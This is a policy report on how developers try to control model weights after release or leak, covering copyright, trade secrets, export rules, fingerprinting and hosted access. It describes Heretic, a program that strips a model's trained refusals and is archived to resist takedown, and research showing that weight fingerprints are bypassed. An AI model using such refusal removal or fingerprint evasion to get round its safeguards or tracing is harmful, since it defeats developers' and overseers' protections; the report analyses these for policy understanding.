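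A broad takedown notice can easily affect people it wasn't meant for. After Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in 2026, its takedown request led GitHub to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. The company later narrowed the request to 96, saying it had reached more accounts than intended.

The DMCA also gives users a way to object. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* describes the procedure: the user sends a counter-notice, and GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has sued by then. A draft counter-notice for llama-dl, dated 31 March, argued that LLaMA was not copyrightable at all. It gave four reasons:

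- Most of the training data was already in the public domain.
- The model had mainly learned facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect.
- The information in the model could not be separated from the way the model expressed it.
- The weights were the functional product of an algorithm, not creative expression.

The first reason is weak because material that anyone can read online is not necessarily in the public domain, and LLaMA's training data included Books3, Presser's own collection of books, many of them still in copyright. The fourth reason is much stronger. The draft left out the simplest objection, that the project contained no weights.

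If Presser sent his counter-notice on 31 March, GitHub would have restored the project between 10 and 14 April, about three weeks after removing it. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, confirms that GitHub restored the material after a counter-notice and that Meta apparently took no further legal action. So no judge considered whether copyright covered LLaMA's weights. Meta had little to gain from a lawsuit, since the torrent would have remained available even if Meta had won, and losing would have weakened every developer's legal position.

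### Whether copyright covers weights

In the United States, copyright protects original expression by a human author. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that copyright did not protect the listings in a telephone directory, however much effort had gone into collecting them. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a machine cannot be the author of a work, and in 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision.

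Both principles make it harder for a developer to claim copyright in its weights. Meta's researchers chose the training data, network design and training settings for LLaMA, but an optimisation program set all 65 billion weights of the largest model. The cost of training doesn't help the claim, because under *Feist* cost is not a reason for copyright protection.

The best argument that copyright covers weights compares them to a compiled program. A compiler automatically turns a programmer's source code into machine code, and copyright covers the machine code even though no human wrote it. But training does not translate the developer's own writing into weights the way a compiler translates source code, and much of the training text belongs to other people. A developer could instead claim that its selection of training data was creative. That might protect the selection, but it is unclear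 why the protection should extend to the weights.

European law has a separate right for databases that took a substantial investment to assemble. This right fits weights poorly because it covers collections of independent items that a user can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing outside its network.

No court seems to have settled whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. Courts have spent much more time on whether developers infringe other people's copyright by training on their work. A developer would have to be careful in arguing both that it owns copyright in its weights and that its training didn't infringe. Plagiarism Today reports that several commentators criticized Meta for training on large amounts of copyrighted material without permission and then using copyright to defend the result.

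### Trade secrets and licences

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It doesn't need a human author, so weights on a developer's own servers qualify as a trade secret much more easily than they qualify for copyright. A gated release can preserve the secret if recipients promise confidentiality. The first LLaMA licence would have been poor evidence of reasonable steps, since it let recipients distribute copies for non-commercial research.

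Trade secret law no longer protects information once it is public. The closest precedent involves a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs that spread across the web in late 1999. The film and electronics companies' licensing body sued people who had reposted it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court threw out an order against one of them because so many people already had the program when the licensing body requested the order that it was probably no longer secret. LLaMA spread within days. The leaker might still owe damages for destroying the secret, but that doesn't stop anyone from using the weights.

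A licence is a contract and binds the people who agreed to it. An approved recipient who posts the weights may have broken its terms, if they clearly ban sharing, but someone who downloads the torrent hasn't agreed to them. More recent Llama licences count any use or distribution of the model as acceptance, but a court would probably want some evidence that the user knew about the terms, and a leaker can leave the licence out of the torrent.

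The legal position of these strangers therefore depends heavily on copyright. If copyright covers weights, they need the developer's permission to copy them and don't have it. If it doesn't, the developer has little legal recourse beyond trade-secret law, whose protection weakens as more people download the weights.

| Legal tool | Against the leaker | Against a stranger who downloads the leak | Main weakness |
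|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Possible | Possible; websites also act on notices without a ruling | Weights may not have a human author |
| Trade secrets | Strong, if the developer took reasonable care | Weak once many people have the weights | Publication ends the secrecy |
| Licence | Strong, if it clearly bans sharing | Doubtful or none | The developer has to identify the leaker |

### Meta's notice to Heretic

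In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a free software project whose program removes a model's trained refusals. The notice concerned models that Meta had let people download. According to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, it arrived by email, and the project removed its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* adds that a service provider sent the notice on Meta's behalf, as in 2023.

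Both accounts draw on Heretic's sarcastic statement, and neither gives the legal basis for the notice, which may have been copyright again or the licence. AboutCode, a project that catalogues software licences, reproduces Llama 4's terms, which forbid many uses, such as spam, impersonation and fake reviews. The usage policy for recent Llama models also bans removing safety measures, which is what Heretic's program does.

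The notice achieved what Meta presumably wanted from Heretic, which had a public name, an email address and repositories to lose. Meta had none of these to act on with the LLaMA leaker. It would also have a weaker case over its newer Muse Glimmer model, because the "clean Apache 2.0 license" that Willison (2026) praised lets people modify the model and redistribute the result.

The Heretic project responded by making its work harder to remove. It opened a mirror of its software with a German host and later added a backup system for models made with the program. According to AI-RADAR's *Heretic Grimoire*, each model comes with a 9 KB recipe from which a user can recreate the modified model in about a minute. A file that small can't contain the weights, so the user presumably also needs a copy of the original model. One contributor's application had preserved ten models this way before they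 disappeared from Hugging Face. A copyright claim against a few kilobytes of settings would be considerably harder to make than one against a modified copy of Llama.

### Torrent archives for open models

Other people have built archives to keep openly released models available if Hugging Face or the uploader removes them. These archives show how a community can organise copies so that a model stays available after any one copy is removed, though collecting leaked weights isn't their purpose.

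Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers torrents of Hugging Face models released under the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences. By its count, more than 669,000 models are eligible. Each torrent can also fetch its files from Hugging Face, so for now users may be getting much of their data from the company the archive is meant to replace. Each file comes with the hash that Hugging Face published, so users can check a copy even after the original is gone.

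There is little evidence that torrents will keep models available forever. The real models listed on Pirate Face's home page have between one and nine seeders, although an illustration there shows a model with 1,240. A 765 GB model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has only one seeder. If Hugging Face deleted that model and the seeder stopped sharing it, the torrent would stop working.

LibreAGI, an archive of open models, is smaller and puts more effort into this problem. Its members earn credit for sharing, based on the model's size and the time they spend sharing it, and they earn four times as much when only one copy remains. A member who runs several programs counts as one copy. People need an invitation or an application to join.

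박정환 downloaded and checked LibreAGI's public catalogue and found that on 30 November 2026 it had 33 entries totalling about 936 GB. Thirty belonged to the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 23 were versions with their refusals removed. All 33 matched the originals on Hugging Face, and all the source repositories were still online without a gate, so LibreAGI had not yet saved anything from disappearing. The catalogue includes the description of every torrent, so outsiders could rebuild the network of sharers if the site closed. While the site is open, a setting in the torrents makes it difficult for non-members to download anything.

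Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, lists two similar archives and argues that the collection as a whole will survive even if some sites fail. That seems right for popular models, which several archives are likely to hold, but less obviously so for obscure models, which are most at risk.

LibreAGI accepts only exact copies of files from public Hugging Face repositories under one of three licences, and its staff review each upload. Those rules should exclude most leaks, but whoever uploads a model to Hugging Face chooses its licence label, so a leaker could deliberately choose a false one. 박정환 found four entries labelled Apache 2.0 whose descriptions referred to a different licence, though these look like innocent mistakes.

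More often, a developer releases a model openly and later regrets it. Adding a gate to the repository or deleting it does not affect archived copies, which the developer gave everyone permission to make.

### Tracing a leak to a recipient

A developer that can't recover the weights may still be able to find out who leaked them. The simplest method is to give each recipient a different download link and record who received which. This would have been enough to identify the LLaMA leaker, who left a personal link in the torrent, but a more careful leaker would delete it. The server's logs can still narrow the search, because the leaker must have obtained the weights before the torrent appeared. If the leak happens very early, the list of suspects will be short.

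A fingerprint puts the evidence in the weights. One approach changes many weights very slightly, following a secret pattern that differs for each recipient. Another trains the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. In principle, ten marks, each present or absent, are enough to tell 1,000 recipients apart, because they allow 1,024 combinations. Mistral's watermark in miqu may have worked in one of these ways, but the company did not describe it.

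Fingerprinting causes problems for honest recipients because each gets a slightly different file. Researchers can't use a single published checksum to confirm that they have the same model, and two laboratories may get slightly different results from the same experiment.

Marking each recipient's copy differently also has a serious weakness when several recipients cooperate. Suppose a developer uses three marks, each either present (1) or absent (0), and gives one recipient 011 and another 101. When the two compare their files, they see that the first two marks differ. They can choose either version of each, so they can produce 001 or 111. Those combinations may belong to two innocent recipients, who would get the blame for the leak.

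### A code for five colluders

The mathematician Gábor Tardos published a solution in 2003. It assumes that colluders can alter only the marks on which their copies differ, because they don't know where the others are. The code needs more marks than a simple serial number, and the required number is

m = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε), with the logarithm rounded up,

where *c* is the largest number of colluders it must withstand and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. For five colluders and a chance of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14. The code therefore needs 100 × 25 × 14 = 35,000 marks, or bits.

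For each position in the code, the developer secretly draws a probability *p*, by a rule that favours values close to 0 or 1. Each recipient then gets a 1 at that position with probability *p*, and otherwise a 0. After a leak, the developer reads the bits from the leaked copy and looks at the positions where it has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 there gains √((1−p)/p) points, and a recipient who has a 0 loses √(p/(1−p)) points. Sharing a rare 1 is therefore strong evidence against a recipient. If only 1% of recipients have a 1 at some position, a match adds about 10 points, while a mismatch subtracts about 0.1.

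An innocent recipient's bits have no connection with the leaked copy, so the gains and losses cancel on average. The total will usually be within a few hundred points of zero, since its standard deviation is at most √35,000, or about 187. Tardos set the accusation threshold at 20 × c × 14, which is 1,400 points here, or about seven and a half standard deviations above zero.

The colluders can't lower their scores that far. Where all five have a 1 or all five have a 0, the leaked copy must match. Because of how the developer chose the probabilities, these forced positions give the group an expected total of about 35,000/π, or roughly 11,000 points, whatever it does at the other positions. That is an average of about 2,200 each, so at least one of the five should be well above 1,400.

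The code is guaranteed only to catch at least one colluder. The one-in-a-million figure also applies to each innocent recipient separately, so with 1,000 recipients, the chance of accusing anyone innocent could be as high as one in 1,000. The guarantee no longer applies if a sixth person joins the group. Raising the limit makes the code much longer because its length grows with the square of *c*. Ten colluders would require 140,000 bits, though later versions of the code are several times shorter.

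A model has plenty of room for a code this long. Even the smallest LLaMA has 6.7 billion weights, or about 190,000 for each of the 35,000 bits. Secret questions and answers would be much harder to use, because the developer would have to teach thousands of them to each recipient's copy without making the model worse.

### What happens to a fingerprint when someone changes the model

Tardos's assumption is also the main difficulty in applying the code to weights. A leaker can change every weight in a model, including the ones that carry marks, and still have a model that works. Many people do this without trying to hide anything.

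Fine-tuning is the easiest of these changes for a fingerprint to survive. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier tests in which fingerprints held up well against harmless fine-tuning. Such training usually changes the weights only a little, and if the new examples don't involve the secret answer, nothing trains the model to change it.

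Quantization can erase marks hidden in the weights. Converting a model from 16 bits to 4 leaves only 16 possible values for each weight within a group, so a tiny change to a single weight usually disappears in the rounding. A pattern spread across many thousands of weights may still leave a statistical trace. A secret question is more likely to survive, because people who quantize a model want it to keep giving the same answers.

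Hobbyists also merge models, often by averaging the weights of several versions of the same original. If one marked copy makes up a fifth of the average, its marks keep only a fifth of their strength. *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong et al., 2024) tested a watermark in the weights and a trained secret response, and found that only the secret response survived merging.

None of these tests involves someone trying to remove the mark. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods lack strong guarantees against an attacker who adapts to them. Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Most of this work also concerns the simpler task of showing that a model came from a particular developer. To trace a leak, the developer must read enough of the mark to tell one recipient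 from hundreds of others.

Yang and colleagues experimented with TaylorMLP, a method for releasing a model in a disguised form that runs but is supposed to hide the original weights. Its designers had argued informally that the disguise would be hard to reverse, but Yang and colleagues found a way to recover the weights. Fingerprints that have passed only informal tests deserve similar caution.

Still, even a modest fingerprint that an expert could defeat can be useful, because it would probably identify someone as careless as the LLaMA leaker.

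### Blame and penalties

A fingerprint, like a personal download link, identifies a recipient's copy but not the person who leaked it. An accused recipient could point out that the developer made all the marked copies and may have kept them, so the leak could have come from the developer's own staff. To rely on a fingerprint in court, a developer would need good records of how it created, sent and stored each copy.

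For most purposes, a developer needs less proof than that. It can refuse to give the recipient its next model, end a commercial contract or ask an employer to investigate. These steps could matter a great deal to a laboratory that depends on early access, and they don't require a court to decide whether weights are copyrightable.

Nobody is publicly known to have been sued, prosecuted or fined for leaking gated weights. Meta has not named the LLaMA leaker, and Mistral's chief executive responded to the miqu leak with a joke. Either leak may have had private consequences, such as a dismissal or a cancelled contract, but those can't deter other recipients who never hear about them.

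Tracing is most useful before a leak. Recipients who know that their copy carries a personal mark have a reason to store it carefully and hesitate to share it, if the developer seems likely to act on what it finds. Once the weights are on a torrent, the developer may learn whose copy leaked, but everyone who downloaded the model will still have it.

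## Why weights cross borders despite export controls

Export law also lets a government limit who gets a model's weights. It applies regardless of who owns the file or whether copyright covers it, and breaking it can be a crime. The United States extended its export controls to the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the change, and repealed it in November 2026.

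### When moving a file counts as an export

Several parties can stop a shipment of chips. The manufacturer knows who ordered them, an airline or shipping company carries them, and the exporter files papers that a customs officer can compare with the contents of the crate. Model weights can be sent abroad as a file without involving any of these parties. The network companies that carry the file usually can't tell an encrypted model from an encrypted film, and nobody expects them to check.

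The legal definition of an export therefore has to cover much more than freight. In the United States, *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the country, "in any manner". The definition also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The destination of a deemed export is the country of that person's latest citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a laboratory in California that gives controlled technology to an Indian citizen on a work visa has exported it to India.

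The University of Pittsburgh warns its staff that a demonstration or a spoken briefing can count as an export, even if nothing leaves the laboratory. A model with 65 billion weights is too large to convey by speech, so the relevant act is letting someone open the files. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires permission to release technology through "access information", such as a password. A presigned link would probably count too, since it also gives access to the files.

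Hosting is the least obvious case. A developer that copies its weights to a server in Singapore has transmitted them out of the United States, even if it owns the server and lets nobody else log in. Since 2016 the regulations have exempted data that stays encrypted end to end, provided the owner doesn't deliberately store it in certain countries. That helps with a backup but not with serving customers from Singapore, because the computers there have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

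### The rule of January 2025

Until 2025, no entry on the US control list dealt specifically with model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added one, numbered 4E091. The E marks the weights as technology rather than equipment or software, so the deemed export rules applied. The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, including later fine-tuning.

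The rule sets out how to count operations. In a simple network, each weight takes about two operations to process one piece of training data and four more to be adjusted afterwards, so training a model with *N* weights on *D* pieces of data takes about 6*ND* operations. The largest LLaMA had 65.2 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly half of one percent of the threshold. Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10^25, still well under half the threshold, so the control would have covered neither leak.

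The control also exempted published weights. Anyone could still release an open model of any size, and could adapt one as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. A second exemption covered closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If an open model appeared whose abilities took 3 × 10^26 operations to reproduce, closed models below that level would no longer be controlled. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

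Under these exemptions, a developer would have been exporting controlled technology if it gave a very large model to 50 approved laboratories around the world, but not if it gave the same model to everybody. The rule did not specify how to treat a leak. Under the general definition, technology is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. The public can get a leaked model, but its owner has never lifted the restrictions.

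Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 listed allies, such as France, Japan and South Korea, could receive controlled weights without a licence. They could keep them in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, which include China. The exporter had to ensure that the recipient had specified security measures in place. The bureau gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet these requirements, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. Companies from anywhere else needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

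| What happens to the weights | Is it an export? | Under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A US developer sends them to a French company | Yes | No licence, if the company meets the security conditions |
| The developer keeps a copy on its own servers in Malaysia | Yes | The same |
| The developer sends them to an Indian university | Yes | Licence required and probably refused |
| A Chinese citizen on a work visa opens them at the developer's California office | Yes, to China | No licence, because the employer is American |
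| A customer abroad uses the model through an API | No, the weights stay where they are | No new restriction |
| The developer publishes them | Not a controlled one | Exempt |
| An approved recipient puts them on a torrent | Probably, once someone abroad downloads them | Illegal without a licence, but nobody is in a position to stop it |

The exception for employees was sensible because the leading American laboratories rely on foreign researchers, but it also exempted the people best placed to copy the weights.

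The bureau also extended the rule to models trained abroad on controlled American chips, even if the weights had never been in the United States. A US cloud company could accidentally become an exporter by training a large model for a foreign customer and handing it over, so the bureau added a warning sign for cloud companies to watch for.

### Repeal, and what applies in late 2026

Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, now under the Trump administration, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had only announced its plan to repeal it. For a year and a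 half, then, a company sending covered weights to India was still legally required to get a licence, although officials had orders not to enforce that requirement.

The department sent a final replacement rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the earlier rule effective 19 November and notes that the department had never enforced it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091.

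As of late 2026, the United States has no export classification for model weights. Unpublished weights are probably still subject to the general restrictions on dealing with embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations, which cover most unpublished technology. But a developer no longer has to check whether its model exceeds a threshold.

The new rule covers chips and the data centres that house them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer belongs to an American company. They also need one for any destination if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its calculations.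 That is around 760 Nvidia H100s, at about 15,800 units each.

That limit makes sense for preventing the training of new models, but it would hardly hinder someone running a stolen one. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3, one of the largest downloadable models, on 32 H100s, about 4% of the limit.

### PGP and the encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government had tried to stop software at the border before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting an encryption program required a State Department licence. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. People posted it on American bulletin boards and discussion groups, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 customs investigators began looking into Zimmermann's role. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone.

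PGP had something like a gate for a while. MIT, which distributed the program from 1994, asked users to confirm that they were American or Canadian citizens or residents and would obey the export rules. Its server revealed the file's location, which changed regularly, only to users who confirmed this. Copies still reached European servers soon afterwards.

Supporters also found a legal route. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, printed to be easy to scan. The government was far less willing to restrict books than disks. It had already let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook containing source code, then barred him from exporting a floppy disk with the same code. For version 5.0, in 1997, PGP's supporters shipped more than 6,000 printed pages to Europe, where volunteers scanned and proofread them to produce an international edition.

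Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it and discuss it with other researchers. The State Department told him that he needed a licence under the export controls. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court panel ruled by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication.

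*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often suggest when they cite it as having settled that code is speech. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 to let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials. Bernstein's case ended in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him. A different appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left room for the government to regulate what code does.

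The controls that failed to contain PGP worked rather well on companies. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in the United States and shipped one with 40-bit keys to the rest of the world. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of those keys in eight days. Millions of people abroad had worse security for several years because Netscape, a company with offices and shareholders, obeyed the law, though anyone who cared enough could download PGP.

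Much of this also applies to weights. A rule can constrain Anthropic or Google, which have lawyers and government contracts, but it is hard to enforce against an anonymous person with a torrent program. Nobody was charged over PGP's spread abroad, and nobody is known to have been charged over LLaMA's. In both cases, the software had spread too widely to recall long before the authorities could have decided how to respond.

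The free-speech argument carries over less well. Bernstein's program was something he had written and that other mathematicians could read, and the panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. No person wrote LLaMA's weights and no person can read them. A developer could still argue that publishing them is part of scientific communication, but it would be starting from a worse position than Bernstein. The book trick would also be a chore. Even the smallest LLaMA, cut to four bits per weight and printed at 5,000 characters a page, would fill about 1.3 million pages. (Proofreading would matter less, at least. One wrong character can stop a program from compiling, whereas a model with a few wrong weights would probably work much as before.)

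Two other differences favour controlling weights. The mathematics behind PGP was public, so a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent. Training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips, so withheld weights are hard to replace. The control also burdens legitimate users less. Encryption is of little use unless the program runs on the user's own computer, but a foreign customer can use a model through an API while the weights stay in the United States. The 2025 rule did not restrict this access.

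### ChatBIT and the Llama model behind it

People who argue for tighter control of weights often cite ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are under the army's Academy of Military Science, described it in a June 2024 paper. They had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for commanders. Reuters reported on the paper that November.

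Accounts differ on which model they used. This matters here because Meta gated the first 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which then leaked, but from July 2023 offered Llama 2 13B to almost anyone who accepted its terms. One copy of the Reuters report, at the Pakistani business site Profit, says only "Llama 13B", as does The Decoder. The copy in The Japan Times (2024) specifies Llama 2 13B, and so does RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. Reuters most likely made its wording more precise after publishing the first version. Both copies of the Reuters report describe the model as publicly available.

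ChatBIT therefore almost certainly began with an open download, not the LLaMA leak. The researchers could have taken their copy from someone else's mirror, but by 2024 they had no reason to. If they used the first LLaMA, the leak would be a more plausible source, since Meta was very unlikely to approve a military academy.

The 2025 rule would not have stopped the researchers even if it had existed in time, because Llama 2 13B took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly 1/640 of the threshold, and Meta had published the model. The only barrier was the ban on military use in Meta's licence, which the researchers ignored.

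It is unclear how much the Chinese army gained. The Decoder reports that the team trained the model on 100,000 records of military conversations, which is a small amount of data for a small model. The paper is good evidence that military researchers were experimenting with Llama, but not that they had built anything a commander would rely on.

### Accusations and consultations in July 2026

The most prominent dispute of 2026 was about chips. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot AI of breaking US export rules to build Kimi K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his post as saying that the company "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. The GB300 belongs to a line of Nvidia chips that US law bars from sale to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation,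 which is the focus of *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. Kratsios himself qualified his claim about the chips' purpose with "likely."

His post makes two accusations that differ in law. Buying banned servers is ordinary smuggling. Renting time on servers that somebody else has legally installed in Thailand moves no chips, and in July it was much less clear that this broke any rule. Morrison Foerster calls the claims in the bureau's November rule about the legality of such past arrangements "significant but contestable". The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was bringing protections on remote access into line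 with those on physical shipment, which suggests the two had not matched before. Thailand is one of the five countries that now need licences.

Moonshot published K3's weights five days after the accusation. If Kratsios was right, the company had spent considerable effort getting around a control on hardware, then made the resulting model freely available to everyone, including Americans.

China's government may be more concerned about this than Moonshot is. According to news reports in July, officials were consulting Chinese AI companies about limiting foreign access to their weights. Such a limit would be a bigger step than 4E091, because Chinese companies mostly publish their models, and keeping foreigners out would require restricting publication itself. It would have no effect on models already online. Whatever came of the consultations, Moonshot published K3's successor on 5 November.

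### Weights, or only chips and hosting

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the fullest official case for controlling weights when it introduced 4E091. It argued that a hostile government can't run a model without its weights or train its own without thousands of advanced chips. The bureau thought a strict rule was all the more necessary because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously" and a single diversion could be permanent.

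Supporters could add that an export control is mainly useful before a leak. A rule that allows weights to be stored abroad only in well-protected data centres reduces the number of places where someone could copy them. It would also let prosecutors charge a leaker with an export offence, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

The opposing view is that a government should focus on chips and data centres, which inspectors can count, because no inspection can rule out a second copy of the weights. Sastry and colleagues make this argument for chips in general terms. The November 2026 rule follows the same logic, although its drafters don't give this as their reason for dropping weights.

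Open models weaken the case for 4E091 further. The bureau declined to control models below 10^26 operations because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had equivalents, so a control "would be ineffective". When it wrote that, it knew of no open model above the threshold. If open models now catch up with the best closed ones in about four months, as Mozilla estimates, then by the same reasoning most closed models will come off the list soon after they appear. A control could still delay foreign access by those months, which a government might think worthwhile for a model with unusual abilities in cyberattacks or biology.

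Hardware controls can slow a rival that wants to train its own models, but they do much less to stop people from using leaked weights. If the smuggling accusations are true, servers cross borders illegally too, and the threshold for remote access is far too high to catch someone who only wants to run a copy. Lowering it to 32 chips would mean checking the customers of nearly every serious cloud company in the world.

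A control on weights would be the better tool against that danger if it applied before the weights leaked. 4E091 applied only when weights left the United States or reached a foreign person. A laboratory in San Francisco could have kept a covered model on an unlocked laptop without breaking the rule, and if someone in another country had broken in and copied it, the intruder, not the laboratory, would have made the illegal export. A government would do more to keep weights from crossing borders by setting security standards for the copies held within its own.

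## Giving access without giving away the file

Weights are easiest to protect when they never leave the developer's servers, and the developer can still let outsiders study the model there. Researchers call this structured access, a term Toby Shevlane popularised in 2022. An approved researcher might send the model questions, fine-tune it, or look at the numbers passing through its layers.

### What researchers can do on someone else's server

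Much research requires only sending a model questions and reading its answers. Researchers can measure how often it gives biased answers, which requests it refuses and how well it does on an exam. Much of the work on bias and misinformation that Meta hoped LLaMA would support consists of reading what a model writes.

Some providers also offer fine-tuning. The researcher uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them and lets the researcher query it. Researchers can use this to test how easily extra training removes a model's refusals, but a provider that screens the examples for harmful content may block that test.

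To find out how a model reaches an answer, researchers need the intermediate values it computes. A server can supply these too. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project based at Northeastern University, does this with open models. A researcher sends a short program, which the server runs alongside the model, and the server sends back only the results the researcher requested. Sending all the values would be impractical. The largest LLaMA has 80 layers, and each outputs 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 1.3 MB per token, so the values for one short novel (100,000 tokens) would take up about as much space as the model itself.

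Other research is much easier with the weights. People who study quantization or merging need to change the file, and people who design chips need to run the model on their own hardware. A hospital may not be allowed to send patients' records to an outside server. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment in five years needs a model that the provider can't retire.

In principle, a developer could host some of this work by letting researchers run any program they like next to the weights. But a program that can read every weight can also copy them, so the developer would have to limit how much data researchers can take out. A researcher allowed to download 1 GB of results a month would need almost 11 years to copy the 130 GB of the largest LLaMA, or under three years after compressing it to four bits per weight. A tight limit offers real protection, but it also rules out experiments that produce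 large results.

### The Mythos access leak

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could improve their security before a wider release. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic had used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

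Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source. The group reportedly included someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. It still had access when the story came out and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

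Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment. That wording suggests the company learned of the problem from someone else. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency management agency (Cal OES), reports three unauthorised users. It also relays Anthropic's statement that the company had revoked their access and had no other concerns about access control. It is unclear when Anthropic did so, but the group had access to the model for at least two weeks.

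David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Adding account holders raises the risk, just as adding recipients of a file does. Lindner also thought that China must already have got in, but this was a guess that nothing public supports.

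Nobody is known to have obtained the weights, although headlines called this a leak of the model. Anthropic could therefore respond in ways that Meta could not when LLaMA leaked.

| | LLaMA, March 2023 | Mythos, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders had | The weights | Use of the model on a server |
| How many people | Probably thousands | Three, according to Cal OES |
| What the developer shut off | One download link | The group's access to the model |
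| What happened to unapproved use | It carried on and spread | It stopped, according to Anthropic |
| What stayed with the users | A working model | Any answers they had saved |

Saved answers could matter for a model like this one. The software industry's convention, as Anthropic describes it, is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to update. If one of the three had found a serious flaw on 21 April and kept quiet, an attacker might have been able to use it until somebody else found and fixed it, however quickly Anthropic closed the account. There is no sign that this happened.

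### Copying a model through its answers

People with ordinary accounts can also take something valuable from a hosted model by distilling it, which means training a new model on its answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The provider's terms may forbid competitors to do it, but the service has to send users its answers to be useful.

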